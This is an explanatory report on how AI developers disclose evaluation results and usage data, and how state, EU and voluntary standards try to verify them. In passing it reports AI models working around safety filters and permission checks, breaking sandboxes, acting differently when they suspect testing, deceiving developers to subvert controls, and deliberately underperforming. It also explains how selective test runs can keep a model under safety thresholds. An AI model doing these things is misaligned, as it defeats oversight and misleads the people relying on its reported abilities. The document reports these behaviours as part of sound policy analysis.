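# Disclosure of AI test results and usage data, and whether liability for false statements can replace independent audits

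## What do AI developers report, and why is it hard to check?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish results from tests of the models' skill and safety, as well as figures on how many people use them and for what. Buyers use these numbers to choose between models, and governments rely on them to judge how dangerous the technology has become. In most cases, though, the company that published the number also ran the test, keeps the records and sells the product. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish some of this information. Policymakers still disagree about whether penalties for false statements will keep developers accurate or whether an independent auditor also has to examine their records.

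### The figures and where they appear

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and either the developer or an outsider can run it. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of how well a model serves clinicians. The test awards points to each answer against a written rubric. Because long answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so OpenAI deducted about 3.5 points from the original score of 68.2. Readers can check the deduction from these figures, but they would have to run the test again to check the original score.

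Developers publish such results in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which accompanies a new model and describes its evaluations and safeguards. System cards have become long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, use of the model inside the company, and the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

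Usage data are aggregate figures on who uses a model, how much and for what. The most familiar are user counts. The Polish outlet Geekweek, in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest* (2026), put the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion. Other figures describe what happens during use. Anthropic's safety filters block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology, and the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

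Usage data also cover a developer's internal use of its models, which matters for safety because employees often work with a model before the public does. Anthropic monitors this use and reported that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish a task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, including what the developer must do in response to evaluation results. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, so its framework required safeguards even for use by its own staff. Anthropic's equivalent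 is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers are those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates.

### Why the developer knows more than its readers

In June 2025, academics and policy experts published a study of how California should approach advanced AI, at the request of the state's governor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the leading AI companies have the most complete information about what their models can do and what risks they carry. The model itself is the least obvious of several sources of this advantage.

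One model name can refer to many versions. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at various points during training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Test scores can differ between versions, so readers need to know which one the developer tested. Anthropic states this for its evaluations, but outsiders often cannot obtain the same version. Help Net Security reported that in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers use Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on and need Anthropic's approval for direct access to Mythos, so they could not easily reproduce either result.

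Comparisons between models also depend on test settings. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it announced that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. It also reported that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh". Running a rival at its most expensive setting tends to widen the cost gap, whatever its effect on the scores. These differences don't make the claim false, and the conditions were public, but a reader who saw only the headline numbers would have had no reason to ask about them.

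Outsiders have the least access to user records. OpenAI measures factual accuracy partly on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error, with identifying details removed. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but nobody outside the company has the conversations. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the average score was lowest, at 15%, for downstream impact, which includes how people use the models. They also accepted that detailed usage data can raise privacy problems, so there is a good reason for some of the secrecy.

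Developers also have a stake in the results. They benefit from high scores on coding or office work, which help to sell a model, and from low scores on dangerous abilities, since high ones can oblige them to add safeguards or hold a model back. Judgements about dangerous abilities can also be disputed. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Within days Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger one of the autonomy thresholds in its safety framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the company could not be confident of this given METR's estimate. The estimate does not strictly contradict Anthropic's decision, because it refers to a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably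 close in ability. Outside readers do not have the data to settle the matter.

Developers sometimes report unfavorable results. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Many wrong figures are probably mistakes. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replaced the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. The change log doesn't include the earlier scores or a description of the fault. In June, Anthropic had made smaller corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two days after publishing it. It had put the wrong model name on figures in three sections and misstated the effort setting at which Fable 5 performed best on one test. In both cases the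 developer found, or at least announced, the errors itself, but the number of unannounced errors is unknown.

### Three ways to make a figure believable

One remedy is for an outsider to repeat the measurement. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, an exercise that OpenAI described as the first of its kind. Specialist firms also test models. Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks to probe AI systems, tested whether instructions hidden in outside content could make GPT-6 Astra take harmful actions. On a set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. Repeating a measurement is persuasive because it does not depend on the developer's word, but it requires access to the right version of the model. It also cannot check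 figures that rest on private records, such as past customer traffic.

Instead of rerunning tests, an auditor can inspect test logs, configuration files and monitoring data to check whether the developer ran the test it described, on the version it named, and whether it left out unfavourable runs. Inspecting records also works for usage data, where there is no test to rerun. But the auditor depends on the developer for access, and the public depends on the auditor's competence and independence.

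Under misleading-statement liability, a company can also face legal consequences for saying something materially false or misleading, whether or not its product harmed anyone. This requires no outside inspection, and it can cover every figure a developer publishes, including those no auditor would have time to examine. It works mainly by giving managers and lawyers a reason to check figures before publishing them. But someone has to discover that a figure was false, and the company that published it usually holds the evidence. Unless an employee comes forward, a lawsuit forces the release of documents, or something similar happens, the threat of liability may have little effect.

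OpenAI's misconfigured health test shows how outside replication, audits and liability differ. An outsider with the public test and access to Astra could have gotten a different score and questioned the published one, without learning the cause. An auditor could have found the faulty configuration if they had chosen to examine this test. Liability might have led OpenAI to double-check the setup before publication, but it would have been a poor way to find the mistake afterwards.

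In a third-party evaluation, an outsider, who may never see the developer's files, tests the model. In an independent audit, a qualified outsider uses the developer's non-public records to check its claims and compliance. People often use "audit" for any outside check, including third-party evaluations, but the two can miss different problems. A third-party evaluation can confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests without showing whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Even if an audit confirms that the developer followed every written step, it can miss a dangerous ability that none of the tests looked for.

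Outside testers also vary in how independent they are. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish third parties from "second-party" contractors, who evaluate a model on the developer's behalf. They recommend that developers disclose how much time and access outside testers had before release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish. Three outside organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release: METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their involvement is reassuring, but how much depends on those conditions.

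Even after all of these checks, an accurate, audited score could be a poor guide to what a model will do outside the test. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### "Trust but verify"

The California report's organising principle is "trust but verify". Under this principle, a state should draw on developers' expertise and have them publish what they know, because they understand their own technology better than anyone else. Others must also be able to validate the developers' claims independently. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability and warn that "transparency alone is insufficient".

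They base that warning largely on the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies' internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Litigation brought the internal documents to light, but decades after the companies knew of the harm. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the following 25 years.

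How far the tobacco lesson applies to AI is debatable. The authors say they are not attributing the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies. Tobacco firms also had no general duty to publish their research accurately, so their case is better evidence against voluntary disclosure than against mandatory disclosure backed by prompt penalties.

The report took no position on particular bills and left the form of verification fairly open. It favoured legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers, who can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service for testing a model's safety. It also suggested that a developer might show some sensitive information only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

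California then wrote much of this approach into law. According to *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, companies design their own risk management under the state's 2025 act, SB 53, and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The study is sympathetic to the law, and several people who worked on it have since joined AI companies or the state agency that receives incident reports. Even so, it concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

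## What does the law make developers disclose about test results?

California requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 2027. The European Union (EU) requires more detailed records, but most of them go to a regulator, not the public. The state laws do not cover many of the figures in a system card, such as how well a model writes code or answers medical questions, so they did not oblige OpenAI to release the HealthBench scores that it later corrected.

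### California's SB 53

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. In the opening findings, the legislature wrote that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required. The act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise what developers report.

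The act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form do not count. The definition leaves out most tests for bias, factual errors or harm to vulnerable users, although these problems may affect far more people.

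Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. Several concern testing. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and what safeguards it applies in response. It must also explain how the developer reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside evaluators. The remaining subjects include incident response and the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a developer adjusts in training. Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

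A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so the act turns what used to be a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. But the developer still writes the framework. The state can enforce a commitment to a particular test, with a particular score as the limit, much more easily than a commitment to "appropriate evaluations", and a company's lawyers may well prefer the vaguer wording for that reason.

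The transparency report is due before or at the same time as a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer has to include seven basic items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a test result. Large frontier developers must add summaries of four further things:

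- the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

They can put all of this in a system card, so the large developers did not need to invent a new document.

Whether a developer must report test results therefore depends on its revenue. A start-up within the revenue limit could train a model above the computing threshold, release it to millions of people and have to publish only the seven basic items. The legislature reasonably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is.

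A developer owes a transparency report only if it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A model used only in-house therefore needs no report, however capable it is. Developers also explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. This gives them some discretion over frequent small updates, which can add up to a considerable change.

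Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing, and the act does not require the office to agree to that schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. The act also lets officials share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the office will publish annual statistics on critical safety incidents, but not on internal-use risk.

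Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This duty does not apply when the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exemption makes sense, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests, but it also means that the public will learn about a worrying result from one only if the developer includes it in a transparency report or volunteers it.

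### Redactions

Developers can black out parts of the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have adopted the same rule in almost the same words.

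Some redaction is clearly necessary, because a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Under the description requirement, readers at least learn that something is missing and why. But developers decide for themselves which redactions are necessary, without approval from any official, and they do not have to send the original to the state. The five-year rule mainly helps an investigator who already has a reason to ask for the original.

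Developers can also leave information out by summarizing, which does not count as redaction. If a company condenses a 100-page risk assessment into two pages, the redaction rule does not require it to explain the omissions or keep the longer document. Because the law requires only summaries of assessments and results, summarizing probably limits what the public sees more than redaction does.

### New York and Illinois

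Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three states now use the same core template.

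| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report test results** | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Large frontier developers |
| **Public at all times** | Safety framework, with material changes and reasons within 30 days | Same, but the framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail" | Same as California, plus a redacted copy and summary of each annual audit report |
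| **Public with each new or substantially modified model** | Transparency report, including summaries of risk assessments, results and third-party involvement | Same | Same, with those summaries in a machine-readable format |
| **Sent only to the state** | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on a schedule the state agrees to | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on a schedule the state agrees to |
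| **Registration with the state** | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| **Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for the framework and audits |

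New York's version is slightly more demanding than California's. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject in the framework. *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), the codified section of New York's law, requires them to describe in detail how they "handle" it. A court may or may not find the difference significant, but the New York wording makes it harder to defend a framework that consists mostly of general principles.

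The law also gives New York officials more power over internal-use summaries. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that wants a different reporting schedule needs the agreement of an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can also pass the summaries to other government bodies. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that current guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. New York exempts the summaries from its public records law, but the exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to section 1421 while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422.

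New York has started to prepare for enforcement. In November 2026 it opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, and it launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will help review their frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must give their names, addresses, major owners and contact people when they register, but no information about tests.

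The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* made one change that bears directly on test results. Large frontier developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This applies even if a developer puts the summaries in a system card, because the provision on system cards covers only the report's content, not its format.

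If every developer published a structured file with the name of each test, the model version, the settings and the score, researchers could compare hundreds of results and notice when a figure changed between releases. Now they have to copy numbers out of long PDF files. However, the act does not define "machine-readable" or list any fields, so a developer might argue that a text file of prose qualifies, since a computer can read it. A common format would probably have to come from developers or further legislation.

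The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when the duty to register begins, but some obligations start later. Developers must have a framework from January 1, 2028, and must arrange their first independent audit from that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) matches the enacted text in giving the 2027 effective date and noting that some obligations, including the audit, wait until 2028, while The Paypers describes the New York and Illinois regimes as both starting at the beginning of 2027.

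The act gives no start date for transparency reports or internal-use summaries, and it has no general effective-date clause. Under Illinois's default rule, a bill that passes before June and contains no date takes effect on the following January 1, which is consistent with Latham & Watkins' date. In 2027, developers will therefore have to summarise assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little, because the companies concerned already need a framework for California.

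### What the state laws leave to the developer

None of the three laws requires developers to run a specific test. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own way of checking them, then reports the results. Two companies could both report that their models fell below the threshold for biological weapons risk even if they used different tests and defined the threshold differently. Readers could not tell from these reports which model was safer.

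The laws also do not address elicitation, the effort that a developer puts into getting a model's best performance in a test. This matters most for dangerous abilities, where a low-effort test produces a reassuring result. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. It will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A developer that allowed one attempt could truthfully report the failure, and no provision specifically requires it to disclose the number of attempts, the tools the model had or the time that testers spent. A developer's framework might contain an enforceable commitment to a certain level of effort, but the developer decides whether to include one.

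The third gap is that none of the laws defines "summary". A developer might write a single paragraph saying that it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, that the model stayed below the threshold and that one outside firm took part. This would touch on the assessment, the result and the extent of third-party involvement, but omit the name of the test, the version of the model, the score and what the outside firm was allowed to see. It is uncertain whether that would be enough. Each state's attorney general can sue over a document that does not comply, and a court might decide that so thin an account is not a real summary. The ban on materially misleading statements would also limit how selective a developer could be. Still, the statutes give judges little guidance on how much detail a summary needs.

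Current system cards go well beyond any plausible legal minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI publish individual scores, test settings and some unfavourable results. The California and Illinois laws encourage developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures but do not require it, so a company could cut its system card to a few pages and might still comply. The laws also do not require developers to update a transparency report when they discover an error in it. A developer that found a misconfigured test after release would have to consider whether leaving the figure in place was misleading, but would have no specific duty to publish a correction or explain what went wrong.

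New York is best placed to close these gaps without a new law. Its office can write regulations, and the act allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could in principle require developers to state the model version, the number of attempts and the testing effort behind each result. California gave its Department of Technology the narrower task of recommending each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but it need not consider whether they can verify the test results.

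### The European Union

EU law requires more detail about tests than the state laws do, but gives the public less right to see the results. Article 53 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, a category similar to the "foundation models" in the state laws. They must document how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. On request, they must give this documentation to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on a model receive separate documents, but the required contents, listed in Annex XII, do not include evaluation results. The public is entitled to a summary of the training data, which does not help in judging a test.

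Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American states, and the Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with little income can be subject to the full duties. Providers of these models must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Annex XI requires a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. The Act does not name particular tests either, but a one-paragraph summary would clearly not meet these requirements.

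The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the Act's detail. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk agree to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report around the time they place a model on the EU market. In it they explain why they consider the risks acceptable, describe their evaluations and mitigations, and include any available reports from external evaluators. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Random sampling prevents providers from choosing the most flattering examples, and officials can use the samples to check whether a model really failed a task or misunderstood the instructions.

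The Code also sets a standard for testing effort, which the state laws do not. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, to match what a realistic malicious user could achieve and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Officials and companies could still disagree about what this general standard requires for a given model, but it gives the AI Office a basis for objecting that a test was too weak. A state attorney general would lack that basis unless the developer had made a similar promise in its own framework.

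Most of this stays confidential. Under the Code, signatories publish a summarised version of their framework and model reports only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office might therefore hold a detailed report with sample outputs while an American reader sees only the summary that state law requires for the same model. A California regulator could not simply ask for the EU version, because the Act protects such documents as confidential and allows the Commission to share them with foreign regulators only under an agreed confidentiality arrangement.

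The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance.

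## What must a test report contain before a reader can judge it?

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40% of the tasks in a test of laboratory skills. To judge that number, a reader needs to know which version of the model took the test, how many tasks there were, where they came from and how the testers scored the answers. The reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, how many attempts it had, how much the score varies from run to run, and how well human experts do on the same tasks. The report should also say who ran the test and what else they ran but did not publish.

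The state laws specifically require only one of these facts, the extent of outside involvement. In 2025 two groups of researchers proposed voluntary reporting standards that would require more of them. STREAM mainly covers the test itself, while Audit Cards focus more on who ran it and under what conditions.

### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. The standard applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but its designers think it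 would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

| Category | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** (3 criteria) | The ability that the test measures and the kind of attacker it concerns; which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
| **Construction and grading** (9) | The number of tasks, and how the developer chose them if it used only some; the answer format, the scoring rule and any departure from the test designer's method; who wrote and checked the answer key; the qualifications, method and agreement of human graders, or the identity, instructions and accuracy of an AI grader |
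| **Elicitation** (3) | The exact model version; which safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them; the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limits |
| **Performance** (3) | The average, maximum or other suitable score; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under different conditions |
| **Baseline** (5) | The number, qualifications and recruitment of human participants, their scores, and their time, resources and incentives; or the reason for having no human baseline, and another comparison |
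| **Interpretation** (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what result would have changed that conclusion; expected improvements in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

The model version matters because safeguards can hide an ability. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero, even if it would answer well once someone bypassed the refusals. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with and without safeguards. If the developer tested only an earlier version, it should estimate how much the released one differs.

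The interpretation criteria make it harder for a developer to change its standard after seeing the results. If it tells a government institute in advance that 60% would be worrying, it cannot easily decide afterwards that 65% is fine.

STREAM also treats secrecy differently from the state laws, which let the developer decide what to redact. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the system card. This is a small audit of the passages the public cannot see. Nobody checks whether the developer's other answers are true, and a developer could get full marks for carefully describing a bad test.

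Three of the standard's designers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, later applied it to real system cards in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They assessed the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in full or in part by at least one card, and the other seven by none. The cards covered individual tests less fully. OpenAI's card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23, and Google's at most 5 of 19. None fully described elicitation or specified what result would have overturned its conclusions. The researchers had picked cards that were unusually detailed for the time, so the typical card would probably have scored lower. System cards have grown since then, so these scores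 don't show how complete the 2026 ones are.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The original figure wasn't dishonest, because OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 system card came out. But a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology, when OpenAI's format was probably just too easy to show the difference.

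Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough because one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. Still, a reader told that a model is somewhat better than its predecessor could judge the risk very differently from one told that it is about as good as an expert.

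### Audit Cards

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, start from the observation that even a technically sound test can mislead if readers know nothing about the circumstances. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, including one by its own developer. Auditors should justify their methods, state their assumptions about how the test relates to the real world, and acknowledge its limits. They should also report six things:

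- who they are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, including the version, the threats they considered, and what would make the result out of date
- how they evaluated it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access and resources they had, such as time, staff, computing power and versions without safeguards
- how the developer chose and paid them, any conflicts of interest, and any contract terms that limit what they can say
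- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

Suppose an outside firm could only send questions to a model, had three days to do so and needed the developer's approval to publish. It could truthfully report that it found nothing dangerous, but this would be much weaker evidence than the same finding from a team with a month and full access. The checklist also raises the possibility of "opinion shopping", in which a developer picks the evaluators most likely to give it a favourable result.

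Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. The reports averaged 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. They did best on acknowledging limits (1.30), what the auditors evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest (0.15). Only three reports gave any details about selection, conflicts or contracts, and those details were mostly about the people hired to provide human baselines. The scale is coarse and the sample is small, but the scoring is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Only two of the 21 rules and company policies that the team examined asked for disclosure of access and resources.

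Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a completed card could contain false statements, and they note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

### How a true score can mislead

Because test scores vary by chance, a developer can get a higher score by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and, for simplicity, the model has a 40% chance of solving each one. The score will vary from run to run, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of five independent results is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so a developer that runs the test five times and publishes only the highest score will report about 45.7% on average. That report would still be true, because the model did get the published score.

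Stating the uncertainty does not solve this problem unless the developer also states the number of runs. The usual 95% margin for one run is about 9.6 points either way, so a published score of 46% would look compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 36% to 56%. Outsiders could repeat the test until they were certain the true rate was 40% and still not prove that there had been other runs, because an honest single run scores 46% or more about 13% of the time. The evidence of the four other runs is in the developer's logs.

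A developer can also make a dangerous ability look weaker by publishing only its lowest run. The lowest of five runs averages about 34.3%. If the developer's safety framework required extra safeguards at 35%, a single run would fall below the threshold about 13% of the time, but the lowest of five would do so about half the time. The developer could then avoid safeguards that the model's true ability warranted.

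"Best of five" can also mean that the testers give the model five attempts at each task and count the best one. Under the same assumptions, the score would then be about 92%, since the model fails a task only if all five attempts fail. The jump would be smaller in real tests, because a model can't do some tasks however often it tries. McCaslin and colleagues include repeated sampling in their example of good elicitation, and it makes sense when testing for dangerous abilities because an attacker can also try more than once. But a reader who sees only "best of five" can't tell whether it added six points to the score or fifty.

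These problems are worse when a test has few questions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model's true success rate is 40%, its score on 33 questions has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the best and worst of several runs could be far apart.

Developers can also publish only the benchmarks on which a model does well, as *GardenBench* (2026) notes, or use different models for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversational style on the LM Arena leaderboard, and this version differed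 substantially from the one the public could download. Each score might have been accurate for the version tested, but it was wrong to let readers assume that there was only one version.

Who paid for a test can also matter. The same review says that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Until readers knew about the access, they could not weigh the possibility that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, though the access doesn't show that it did.

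Developers often leave out a test for innocent reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Several leading models already score above 90 on it, so it no longer distinguishes them. Developers may also drop a test because of cost or strategy, and outsiders can't always tell which reason applied. A short list of the tests a developer ran but left out, with reasons, would be more useful than a rule requiring it to publish everything.

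The evidence that developers do this systematically is mixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' abilities on nine benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported with their abilities on ten that none had. If developers were tuning models to the tests they reported, or choosing flattering tests to report, models should look better on the nine, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some reassurance against the most cynical view, although a study of only 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect.

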